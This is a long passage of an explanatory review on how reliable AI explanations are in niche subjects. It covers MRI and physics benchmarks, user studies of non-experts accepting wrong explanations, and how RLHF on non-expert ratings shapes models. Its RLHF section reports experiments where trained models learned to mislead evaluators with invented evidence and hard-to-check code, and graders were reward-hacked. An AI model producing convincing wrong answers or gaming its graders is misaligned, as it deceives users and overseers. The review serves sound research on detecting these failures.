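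Some of the wrong answers were plausible statements about MRI in general and would look right to almost anyone, but they would mislead someone at a GE console. Asked about a technique for speeding up GE scans, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered GRAPPA, a widely used MRI term, when the GE term is ARC. In another answer, it confidently sorted image artifacts into three types that don't match the GE manual's classification. *CyberCertBench* (2026) found a similar pattern in computer security, where difficult questions required details of one company's products and easy ones covered standard definitions.

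The scores without options are probably too low. Radau checked 136 of Sonnet's graded answers and judged the grading model too strict on 13 and too lenient on one. If the same net error of 12 in 136 applied to all of Sonnet's answers, its score would rise from 58% to about 67%. That correction is rough, because the paper describes the 136 as including every question from the two harder levels, but those levels contain 231. The corrected score would still be 28 points below Sonnet's score with options.

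Repeating the questions or looking for hedged wording would not have exposed most of the errors. GPT-5.4 made 40 errors on its first attempt at the multiple-choice test. On its second, it changed only 17 answers, so it repeated at least 23 of those errors. In the open-ended answers, Radau found no reliable connection between words such as "maybe" and mistakes.

Radau did not let the models search the web or read the manuals, and newer models may recall more. The test also has only one human author. Still, the result shows that a model's grasp of a field is a misleading guide to its knowledge of a niche subject within it.

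### Effects that a model leaves out

The best answer sometimes includes something the user did not ask about. *Physical-Hazard Evaluation of Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a pilot study in physics, tested this with twelve everyday requests that each involved an unmentioned danger. In one, someone plans to tip a tall, full freezer onto one corner and "walk" it across the kitchen, but asks only how long to wait before switching it back on. A good response warns that the freezer could topple.

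Eight models answered each request four times in May 2026. Four other models judged whether each response mentioned the danger and whether it explained the cause. When a response missed the danger, the model got one follow-up question about whether anything in the situation could go wrong or be unsafe.

Five of the eight models scored at least 0.95 out of 1 for raising the danger without help. Qwen3.7-Max scored 0.85, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 0.67 and Grok 4.3 0.41. After the follow-up, every model scored at least 0.94. Only the weaker models often omitted a relevant effect, and they could usually identify it when asked.

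The models had more trouble explaining the cause. In one request, a user had kept working while a wallpaper steamer puffed steam over one hand. Steam burns so badly because it releases about 2.3 million joules per kilogram as it condenses, roughly eight times what the resulting water releases as it cools to skin temperature. All four judges accepted the explanation in only about 3 of 32 responses, rising to about 4 after the follow-up. The models nearly always warned about the steam once asked, so a user would have received good advice with an incomplete reason.

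The pilot is too small to rank the models. One person wrote all the requests, no outside experts checked them, and no people answered them for comparison. The judges may also have rejected nearly correct explanations for lacking the term "latent heat". The follow-up mentions safety, which is itself a clue. A similar question about a radio explanation, such as "When does this not hold?", might bring out a condition that the explanation omitted, but the pilot did not test that.

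### Why choosing an answer is easier than explaining one

Lucky guesses account for only part of the gap in the MRI results. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 26.6% of the questions about GE scanner operations correctly without options. If it had guessed at random on the others when it had four options, its score would have been

0.266 + 0.734/4 ≈ 0.45.

Its actual score was 92.6%. Guessing explains about 18 points of the 66-point gap between the two formats, and strict grading may explain some more. Most of the rest must come from the options themselves. A model may recognize a term it would not have produced, or it may rule out the three wrong options.

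The length of the options can also reveal the correct answer. In 85% of Radau's multiple-choice questions, the correct option was more than 30% longer than the average wrong one. On the harder questions, models were 8 to 20 points more accurate when the lengths were unbalanced in this way. Correct options may be longer because a statement often needs a qualification to be strictly true. If so, the test supplies a qualification that a model might leave out of an explanation.

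Radau repeated the questions without the list of options, but with a user who suggested a plausible wrong answer and asked whether the model agreed. Overall scores rose by 2 to 7 points, even though the suggestion was wrong, because it ruled out one possibility and indicated what kind of answer the question required. However, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score on questions about image artifacts fell from 85% to 75%.

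An explanation also requires decisions that a short answer does not. In the radio example, a model that has given the share of power reflected must still decide what to write about that power. Models have to choose which cause to give and which condition to mention without a list of options.

*QuArch* requires contributors to submit a reason with each correct answer, so researchers can remove the options and compare a model's free response with both the answer and the reason. Someone could adapt the amateur radio question pools in the same way, with a licensed amateur marking the reasons. Memorizing the answer letters would then help a model little, though it could still repeat reasons it had learned from a study guide.

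## Can readers without the expertise spot the errors?

A medical physicist could tell that GRAPPA was the wrong name for a GE technique. Most people who ask a model about a niche subject could not, because they are **non-experts**, readers without training in that subject, however skilled they are in others. They may judge a wrong explanation correct (**false acceptance**) or a correct one wrong (**false rejection**). Researchers have measured both kinds of mistake, but in school science, medicine and general knowledge rather than in radio or psychoacoustics.

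### Skill, time and a search engine

Web access doesn't always enable a capable outsider to check a technical answer. *GPQA* (Rein and Bowman, 2023) contains 448 multiple-choice questions written by specialists in biology, physics and chemistry. People who had or were pursuing a PhD in the relevant field got 65% right, or 74% excluding clear mistakes they recognized afterward. Highly skilled non-experts got 34% right, even with unrestricted web access and an average of more than 30 minutes per question.

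Each question has four options, so some of the right answers were guesses. By the formula used in the radio exam example, the experts could answer about 53% of the questions without guessing, and the skilled non-experts could answer about 12% after half an hour of searching.

The specialists wrote the questions to be hard to answer by searching, so questions about a niche hobby would often be easier to look up. GPQA also tests whether people can find an answer, not whether they can judge an explanation they are given. Judging could be easier, because an explanation supplies search terms and may contain contradictions, or harder, because a plausible reason may convince a reader who would otherwise have stayed unsure.

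Li, Song and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment closer to ordinary use. In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, they describe building a chatbot for introductory statistics and programming it to make specific factual errors. The 177 participants, a mix of college students and adult learners, worked through practice problems and could consult the chatbot, an online textbook and search engines as they liked. Participants could report a problem using a button under every reply, and they earned a small bonus for reporting problems.

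The learners had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), a release from Li's university. Learners who encountered the errors averaged 25% to 30% on the practice problems, compared with 60% to 66% for a group whose chatbot made no errors.

The 15% may understate how often learners had doubts, since someone can distrust a reply without pressing a button. But the practice scores don't depend on the button, and they were lower by at least half. Li and colleagues describe the design as quasi-experimental, so differences between the groups could explain part of the gap, but probably not 30 points or more.

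Some learners checked a reply only if it conflicted with what they already believed. This is reasonable for someone who knows the subject, but a beginner may have no belief that the error contradicts. Others assumed the chatbot knew better. Learners who trusted it less correctly reported its errors more often, while non-native English speakers and people with little chatbot experience reported fewer. The errors lowered practice scores most among women and people who knew little statistics beforehand.

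The learners had a textbook available the whole time, and thousands of others cover introductory statistics, so a shortage of correct material cannot explain these results. A newcomer to feed lines or loudness would usually have less to check against. However, the researchers chose the errors themselves, and errors that a model makes on its own might be easier or harder to notice.

### Does training protect people from a convincing explanation?

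*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared how the public and doctors respond to wrong explanations. In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training looked at photographs of skin and decided whether each showed a harmless mole or melanoma, a dangerous cancer. Each person judged 12 images with and without help from an image-recognition program, which classified ten correctly and two incorrectly.

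Some participants saw only the program's prediction and its confidence. Others also saw a heat map of the regions that had influenced the prediction, a set of similar images with the same label, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, once participants had the program's help:

| Help given | Program right | Program wrong |
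|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Prediction and heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Prediction and similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Prediction and written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The written explanation helped the most when the program was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. Most of that harm came from the wrong prediction itself, which led to a loss of 14.6 points when shown without an explanation. Adding the explanation increased the loss by 6.5 points. After Xu and colleagues adjusted for differences between participants, that increase was 4.8 points, with a margin of error from almost zero to about nine.

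Because the program was usually right, written explanations still produced the largest overall gain:

(10 × 13.4 − 2 × 21.1) / 12 ≈ 7.7 points, compared with 4.8 for the bare prediction.

Explanations from a less accurate program could do more harm than good. Compared with a bare prediction, the explanation added 4.8 points when the program was right and subtracted 6.5 when it was wrong. If those effects stayed constant, explanations would help overall only if the program was right more than 6.5/(4.8 + 6.5), or about 58%, of the time. Models can be much less accurate than that in a niche subject, as they were on the open-ended questions about GE scanners.

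The explanations rarely invented a medical sign, but more often described an ambiguous feature as if it were clear. In one case the program labeled a harmless but irregular mole as melanoma, and GPT-4V supported the label with "The shape of one half does not match the other half". A reader could see some asymmetry in the photograph and feel that the evidence was sound. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing. The researchers' instructions to GPT-4V may have encouraged a confident tone, so another model or prompt could have a smaller effect.

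In a second experiment, 153 primary care doctors had the harder task of naming up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph. Wrong predictions barely affected their accuracy. This is weak evidence of resistance, because without help the doctors' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy had little room to fall.

For a fairer comparison, 320 medical students did the same task as the doctors. More of the students than the doctors were "deferential", meaning they got every image wrong that the program got wrong. Participants with more expertise in skin conditions were less likely to be deferential. The label is imperfect because it also fits someone who ignored the program and made different mistakes on those images. Still, the comparison suggests that expertise helps people catch the program's errors.

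The study appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, Xu suggests that experts check an explanation against what they already know, while less experienced people may treat the explanation itself as evidence. The doctors also gained less from written explanations than from predictions alone, although the difference could be due to chance.

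Even doctors became more deferential when they saw the program's output before making their own diagnosis. With written explanations, the share of deferential doctors was 19 percentage points higher when the output came first, but average accuracy after both rounds was about the same either way. For a reader of technical explanations, writing down an expected answer before asking the model would be an easy precaution, though a complete beginner may not have an answer to write down.

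### Length and confident wording

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, examined which features of an explanation influence readers. Each of the 301 American participants read a model's answers to 40 questions and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered academic multiple-choice questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. All three models are now obsolete, but the results about human readers are probably less dated.

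The researchers scored the estimates by how often a randomly chosen correct answer got a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations scored between 0.59 and 0.60. The models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78 on the same questions, so they contained useful information about the models' reliability that the explanations did not convey.

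In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length and wording of the explanations. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had 24 to 34. The briefest replies gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". Readers had more confidence in long explanations than in short ones, and more in short ones than in the briefest replies. The longer explanations did not make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They scored 0.54 on this with long explanations and 0.57 with the briefest replies, a difference too small to matter.

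Readers gave much lower ratings to answers that began "I am not sure" than to answers that began "I am sure". To simulate a model that expressed its doubts accurately, Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings of answers whose wording happened to match the model's internal probability. These ratings separated right answers from wrong ones better than before.

Readers who can tell that an answer is doubtful may still not know the right one. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants' own answers did not become more accurate when the wording matched the model's confidence. When participants overruled a model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. The method also relies on the model's internal probabilities being a good guide to accuracy, but the small post-trained models that answered questions about obscure names were often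 confident and wrong.

Similar changes had mixed results for learners. In *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), a less wordy chatbot helped learners detect errors that involved faulty logic, but it did not lead them to consult other resources more. A chatbot that always expressed uncertainty led learners to adopt fewer of its wrong answers, with mixed effects on what they learned. The uncertainty was the same in every reply, so it could not help learners tell which replies were wrong.

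### Sources and contradictions

Many assistants now add links to their answers, which could help a reader or only make the answer look trustworthy. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 308 American adults. Each participant answered eight yes-or-no questions with help from a fictional model called Theta, which was right about four and wrong about four. Theta's answer came alone, with a one-paragraph explanation, with three links, or with both.

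Real models had written the material in advance. To get an explanation for a wrong answer, the researchers asked ChatGPT why that answer was correct. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta:

| Theta's answer came with | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
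| An explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

In the first two rows, people agreed with wrong answers more than with right ones because Kim and colleagues used only questions that fewer than half of the people in a trial run had answered correctly. Comparisons between rows are therefore more informative. An explanation raised agreement whether Theta was right or wrong. Links alone raised agreement with right answers and lowered agreement with wrong ones by ten points. When a wrong answer had both an explanation and links, agreement was nearly the same as when it had neither.

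Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link. When Theta was wrong and provided links, people who opened at least one got only 37% of the questions right, compared with 24% for those who opened none. Careful people may be more likely to click, which could explain some of that difference.

These links led to real, relevant pages that were mostly accurate. In a niche subject, a link may instead lead to a page that repeats the same myth, and in the HalluHard experiments many real sources did not support the claims they were cited for.

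Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One affirmed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. People agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when its explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it did not. The contradictions helped, but most people missed or disregarded them, even though spotting them took no special knowledge. The contradictory and consistent explanations covered different questions, which may account for some of the gap.

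### Arguments for and against an answer

Another way to help readers is to present the case against an answer along with the case for it. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tried this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, using mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. They recruited high school graduates, who had studied the basics but could rarely solve such problems. Each participant judged eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment.

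The experiment had five groups of 25 people. One saw only the answers. The others also saw the model's full reasoning text, a summary of that text, an argument that the answer was correct, or arguments for and against it. These are the shares of answers that participants judged correct:

| Shown with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60.4% | 54.2% |
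| Full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Participants who saw both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers, which is promising but far from established. Each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so a difference between two groups could easily be due to chance unless it reached about 14 points, and the largest difference in the last column is 11.

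The paper also draws firmer conclusions than its numbers allow. It says only the two-sided format improved judgments of both right and wrong answers, but summaries also improved both, by a smaller amount. It reports that reasoning text and one-sided arguments increased "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong, but in its own table false trust was highest, at 47.3%, in the group that saw no explanation. The figures do support the narrower claim that a one-sided argument raised acceptance of right answers by about 14 points without helping people reject wrong ones.

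People were also poor judges of which explanations had helped them. Participants rated one-sided arguments helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer 83% of the time, more than any other kind of explanation, although a separate model had written those arguments after the answers existed. When participants who saw the full reasoning text found it helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they did not find it helpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. This fits the warning by Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, that people mistake the form of such text for evidence of understanding.

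The two-sided format may work because seeing only weak objections gives a reader some reason to accept an answer. The case against one correct solution to an integral consisted of slips that someone might have made, such as forgetting to divide by two. For a wrong answer, the objections might include the actual mistake. Anyone can ask a chatbot for the case against its own answer, but a model that has learned a myth from many documents may not produce the objection that exposes it.

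### Engineering students who caught most of the errors

The most encouraging result comes from a Duke University study, *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions* (Deutsch and Oca, 2026), which used two well-known tests of basic physics. Deutsch and Oca first gave GPT-5.1 screenshots of 20 mechanics questions and 26 electricity and magnetism questions. They asked each question 100 times in separate conversations, and the model had to reply with only the letter of an answer.

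| | Mechanics | Electricity and magnetism |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 20 | 26 |
| Correct replies | 76% | 57% |
| Questions right all 100 times | 11 | 11 |
| Questions never right | 3 | 2 |

On two of the mechanics questions, GPT-5.1 gave the same wrong answer in all 100 trials. On one of the electricity questions, it gave the same wrong answer 87 times and never gave the right one. A reader who asked one of these questions twice and compared the replies would usually not catch the error. The model may have misread some of the diagrams, so the scores don't show how well it would do on the same physics questions written in plain text.

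The researchers then showed 38 engineering students four of GPT-5.1's solutions, each with a brief reason, and asked them whether each was correct. Two of the four were wrong, and both came from questions that the model usually got wrong in the same way.

| Solution | Students who judged it correct | Students who judged it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanics, wrong | 2 | 36 |
| Electricity and magnetism, wrong | 4 | 34 |
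| Mechanics, right | 34 | 4 |
| Electricity and magnetism, right | 26 | 12 |

The students accepted 6 of 76 wrong solutions (7.9%) and rejected 16 of 76 correct ones (21.1%). (One sentence in the paper's results section reverses this comparison, but the discussion section has it right.) The students were highly confident in most of their judgments, whether or not those judgments were correct.

Students who used AI more often made fewer correct judgments, with a correlation of −0.36. Deutsch and Oca present this as a link between AI use and poor error detection. But the score covers all four solutions, and 16 of the 22 mistakes came from rejecting a correct one. Frequent users may therefore have had more trouble recognizing correct solutions than detecting errors.

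Sampling error alone means that, with 76 judgments, the true rate of false acceptance could be anywhere from about 4% to 16%. The study also used only two wrong solutions, and a third might have fooled many more students. The volunteers all came from one university, and people who answer a flyer about AI errors may be unusually interested in finding them.

### Why did the engineering students do better?

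Li's learners rarely reported an error, while the Duke students rejected more than nine in ten wrong solutions, possibly because the Duke students were more suspicious. Suspicion alone would have made them reject correct solutions too, so the difference between the acceptance rates for correct and wrong solutions is a better measure of whether readers can tell them apart.

The last column of the next table shows what those rates would mean in use. Suppose 10% of a model's answers are wrong. If readers accept a share c of the right answers and a share w of the wrong ones, the share of accepted answers that are wrong is

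0.1w / (0.1w + 0.9c).

| Readers | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Difference | Wrong among accepted, if 10% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deutsch and Oca, brief reason | 78.9% | 7.9% | 71 points | 1% |
| Palod and colleagues, both sides | 67.7% | 46.9% | 21 points | 7% |
| Palod and colleagues, argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16 points | 8% |
| Kim and colleagues, links only | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5 points | 9% |
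| Kim and colleagues, explanation only | 78.2% | 82.8% | −5 points | 11% |

If 10% of answers were wrong, keeping only those the Duke students approved would reduce that share to about 1%. Keeping only those the other groups approved would hardly change it. But because the Duke students were cautious and so few answers were wrong, about two-thirds of the answers they rejected would be right.

A warning does not explain the difference, because Palod's participants also knew that some solutions might be wrong, as the Duke students did, and earned money for each correct judgment. Li's learners had a report button under every reply and a bonus for using it. Warnings may still be necessary, since people who expect no errors have little reason to look for them, but they were not enough for Palod's participants or Li's learners.

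Prior teaching is a better explanation. Deutsch and Oca accepted only students who had taken or were taking mechanics or electricity and magnetism, and both tests cover the basic concepts of those courses, so the students were not really non-experts on these questions. Other experiments support this explanation. Medical students deferred to wrong predictions more than doctors did, and chatbot errors did the most harm to those of Li's learners who had known little statistics. Among Palod's participants who saw no explanation, those who claimed to know the answer immediately made 80% of their judgments correctly, compared with 47% for those who said they could not solve the problem, though these subgroups are small.

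The Duke students also had an easier task than Li's learners. They saw a complete question with its answer options and only had to judge one solution at a time. A student could solve the problem and compare their answer letter with GPT-5.1's without reading the model's reasoning. Li's learners had to notice a false statement while trying to learn the material and finish the practice problems. Someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject is in much the same position as Li's learners, usually without any answer options or a separate request to look for errors.

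The type of error probably matters as well, but the experiments offer little evidence on it. Kim, Palod and the Duke researchers all tested wrong answers. None tested a right answer with a false reason, as in the matching unit example, or an explanation that leaves out a condition. Both errors are probably harder to notice than a wrong answer.

The teaching also has to be in the right subject. A degree in electrical engineering may help someone question the false radio explanation, but it gives them no particular reason to doubt the one about loudness.

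## Does rating by non-experts teach models to sound right?

The errors that readers accept can also shape what models write, because developers train models on people's ratings of their answers. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is part of post-training and has three steps:

1. People compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one.
2. Software trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices by giving each answer a score.
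3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and software adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more probable.

The scores in step 2 usually follow this formula:

chance that raters prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The formula that turns raters' choices into scores doesn't account for whether an answer is true. Raters who can't tell right from wrong will choose by what they can see, such as confidence, length and layout, and the scores will reflect those features. The formula also assumes that all raters judge the same way, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that they differ in expertise and attention.

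### A blind spot in numbers

Suppose an amateur asks how much power a standing wave ratio of 3:1 wastes. One answer is that it depends on the cable and is usually much less than a quarter. The other is that exactly 25% is lost. The acceptance rates below are invented:

| Rater | Accepts "it depends" (true) | Accepts "exactly 25%" (false) |
|---|---|---|
| Radio specialist | 95% | 10% |
| Non-expert | 60% | 80% |

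To keep the arithmetic simple, let an answer's reward be the share of raters who accept it. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. With a penalty of strength β, the best strategy multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the model starts out giving the true answer 75% of the time and β is 0.1, training on the non-experts' ratings gives

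false : true = (0.25 × e^8) : (0.75 × e^6) ≈ 2.5 : 1.

The model now gives the false answer 71% of the time, up from 25%. With specialists' ratings it would almost never give it.

The harm comes from the non-experts' consistent preference for the false answer. If they had been unable to tell the answers apart and had accepted both equally often, the rewards would have been equal and the model would have stayed at 75%. A few specialists can outweigh that preference if they favor the true answer strongly enough. Here, the true answer gets a higher average reward once specialists supply about 19% of the ratings.

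### Assertive wording and missed errors

An early test of what raters miss came from Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They used models that are now obsolete to write product descriptions, news summaries and how-to guides. Hidden instructions made some of the answers assertive and others cautious. Online workers marked the errors in each answer, and the researchers checked a sample themselves. These are the shares of answers that each group marked as factually wrong:

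| Wording | Online workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |

When the wording was assertive, the researchers found about eleven times as many wrong answers as the workers did, but less than twice as many when it was cautious. The workers had instructions to check facts on Google or Wikipedia, but they earned £0.60 for each pair of answers, which works out to less than three minutes per pair at the median hourly pay.

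Besides differing in tone, the cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers also knew what they were looking for, and they say their own labels were not strictly unbiased.

A separate group of workers gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 5. Assertiveness correlated with that score at 0.68, though better answers may have seemed more assertive. In an earlier experiment, refusing to answer lowered the overall score far more than a factual error did, so training on such scores would discourage models from declining to answer. Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models with the same quality scores. They call this preliminary evidence because the models differed in other ways.

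*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) later found the same preference in reward models, which favored confident responses regardless of quality. It reports that correcting the rewards for this bias made models better calibrated without reducing their accuracy. This preference may partly explain why confident wrong answers became more common during post-training in the study of obscure names. *Machine Bullshit* (2025), which tested two small Llama models, concludes that RLHF systematically increases indifference to truth.

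Reward models can add preferences that people don't have. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared reward models' choices with human ones and found that they differed by more than 50% on vague answers and on jargon, but by only about 15% on structured layout. The preference for structured layout therefore seems to come largely from people, while much of the preference for jargon comes from the reward model.

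### Do expert raters reward different things?

Two public websites allow a comparison between ordinary users and researchers. On each site, users see two models' answers to a question and vote for one. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu et al., 2025) analyzed about 12,000 votes from the general public on answers with web citations. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2025) collected over 20,000 votes on answers about scientific literature, initially from 102 researchers who had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers.

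Both teams used the formula from step 2, with extra terms for features of the answers. A positive number in the table means that answers with more of that feature tended to win votes. A value of 0.33 for length means that an answer one unit longer on the study's scale would win about 58% of votes against an otherwise equal answer.

| Feature | General public | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Greater length | 0.334 | 0.141 |
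| More citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Citations that support the claim | 0.285 | 0.155 |
| Citations that do not | 0.273 | −0.154 |

Irrelevant citations were associated with winning votes from the public almost as strongly as supporting citations were, but with losing votes from researchers. The researchers' figure also includes citations that contradicted the claim. Training a model on the public votes could therefore reward irrelevant citations nearly as much as supporting ones.

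Expertise may not explain the whole difference. The questions differed, and SciArena removed most formatting and gave both models the same papers to work from. The results are also correlational and depend on the method of analysis. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed 12,249 of the researchers' votes, accounting for how much the two answers differed in content. They found that length had no significant effect and that answers with more citations were 3.5 percentage points less likely to win, although researchers did prefer a wider range of sources.

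Replacing human raters with models does not necessarily remove these preferences. Hou and colleagues gave the same pairs to four openly published models, which could not open the cited papers. Gemma and Qwen strongly preferred longer answers, although the researchers who rated the pairs had not.

### An experiment on misleading answers

None of these comparisons shows that training on ratings makes wrong answers harder to catch. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this directly in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by asking people to judge answers that two small models gave before and after training.

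In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a story and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could consult the story but had only three minutes to decide. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, too long to read carefully in that time. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases.

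The reading models trained on one of two reward models. One imitated earlier judgments of arguments about such stories, and the other imitated general chatbot preferences. For programming, the reward was simply whether a program passed the two easiest tests, a stand-in for a hurried human check. These are the shares of wrong answers that evaluators accepted:

| Task and reward | Before training | After training | Rise |
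|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 points |
| Reading, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 points |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 points |

The paper's abstract gives the first and last rises as "24.1%" and "18.3%", but these are percentage points. In relative terms, false acceptance rose by about 60% in both cases. The models' accuracy hardly changed.

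The wrong arguments had become more consistent and contained more convincing invented evidence. The wrong programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the evaluators wrote. One of these passed only 26.8% of the official tests. Lack of effort doesn't explain the result, since the programming evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540).

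When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded only correct answers, accuracy improved and false acceptance rose much less. This suggests that the faulty reward was the cause.

### Faults in the reading experiment

The reward was more flawed than readers of the paper were likely to realize. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that neither reward model for the reading task received the story. Each received only the question, the two options and the argument, so it could reward an argument for sounding plausible but could not check it against the story.

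The model in training was also poorly placed to find the right answer, because the software cut each story to its first 482 tokens. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check the shortened stories, and it classified about 88% as lacking enough information to settle the question. GPT-4o was a reasonable choice for this check because it identified the correct answer from the full story more than nine times in ten. Without that information, the model in training couldn't find the right answer and could raise its reward only by arguing better. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model ended up choosing the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

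They then fixed the version with the general reward. They gave both models the full story, replaced the old model with a newer Llama model that had room for it, and required the model to reason before answering. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, accuracy had stayed near the 50% expected from guessing.

In a further run, Chandna and colleagues kept the newer model and prompts but withheld the full stories again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, as expected, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the original model could not learn to be right, but doesn't fully explain why it got worse. The older model or the original prompts must have contributed.

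The programming task had similar but milder faults. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues would be "somewhat surprised" if these faults explained most of the effect. They did not rerun that experiment, retrain a model with the task-specific reading reward, or repeat any version of the human study. Their repaired model is more accurate, but nobody has measured whether its remaining errors are more convincing to people.

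The original authors replied that they had made the rewards flawed on purpose, but had not told the model to deceive anyone or explicitly rewarded deception. They argued that training software commonly shortens text, and that withholding the story imitated raters who have no time to check a long document. Chandna and colleagues countered that judges in the earlier work had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations, and that the original paper never mentions withholding the story. A table in the paper's appendix does list the reward models' inputs without the story. But it also omits the story from the inputs of the model in training, which did receive part of it, so a reader could not have learned much from the omission.

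The experiment still supports the narrower conclusion that, when a reward cannot detect correctness, training against it can produce wrong answers that fool people who have the evidence in front of them. It does not show that ordinary RLHF has this effect, or how large it would be. Chandna and colleagues accept that the incentive is real.

The faulty setup is more realistic for niche subjects than it was for reading. A non-expert who rates an explanation of feed lines sees a question and an argument but doesn't know the facts that would settle the question, much like the reward model that didn't have the story. The language model may lack those facts too. But raters can look things up, and niche questions probably make up a small part of any developer's ratings, so the rises of 18 to 24 points don't predict what happens in practice.

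### Expert ratings and checkable rewards

One remedy is to have specialists rate the answers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists "fluent wrong answer is preferred" as a common error in preference data, and recommends expert labels, fact-checking and retrieved sources. Cost is an obstacle. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes how one team built its reward models, says that human annotators may lack expertise in some mathematics and programming problems. The team gave those problems to language models with tools, which it considered the only practical alternative to expensive experts.

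Software could also give more weight to raters who seem reliable. This helps with careless raters, but if the software measures reliability by agreement with the majority, it could rank the only specialist as the least reliable.

Another remedy is to reward answers that software can check, such as a program that passes its tests or a number that matches a known result. When software can't check the answer, training needs a grading model with a list of criteria, and the grader's quality can matter a lot. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a weak grader increasingly gave medical answers credit that a panel of stronger graders would have refused. The rate of undeserved credit started near 39% and rose by about 25 points during training. With a better grader, answers kept improving until training ended.

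*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) is more optimistic and concludes that post-training is robust to erroneous rewards, though it does not examine which errors cause which results. The kind of error may explain the disagreement. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested checkers that accepted numbers close to the right one. A checker that accepted near misses in only one direction, either too high or too low, made fewer mistakes at first than one that accepted both, but it led to worse training, apparently because it steadily pushed the model in that direction. Raters who share a myth can cause the same problem, since those who believe that reflected power is lost will keep rewarding overestimates of the loss.

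*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) recommends checking whether the wrong answers a grader accepts are ones the model already gives to many different questions. In amateur radio, for example, a developer could search hundreds of answers for "reflected power is lost" before using any ratings of them.

With checkable rewards, software can confirm a figure such as the 71 watts in the radio example, but not the reason given for it. A list of criteria could require the right reason and the condition that explanations usually omit, but someone who knows the subject would have to write the list.

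## Can automated checks find the errors first?

Specialists' time is expensive, so it makes sense to have software check explanations first. A check is worth running if it has a high **catch rate**, the share of errors it finds, and doesn't flag so many correct explanations that an expert must read nearly everything anyway. Software can ask a model the same question repeatedly, look up each claim in other documents, or have a second model judge the explanation.

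### Asking the same question ten times

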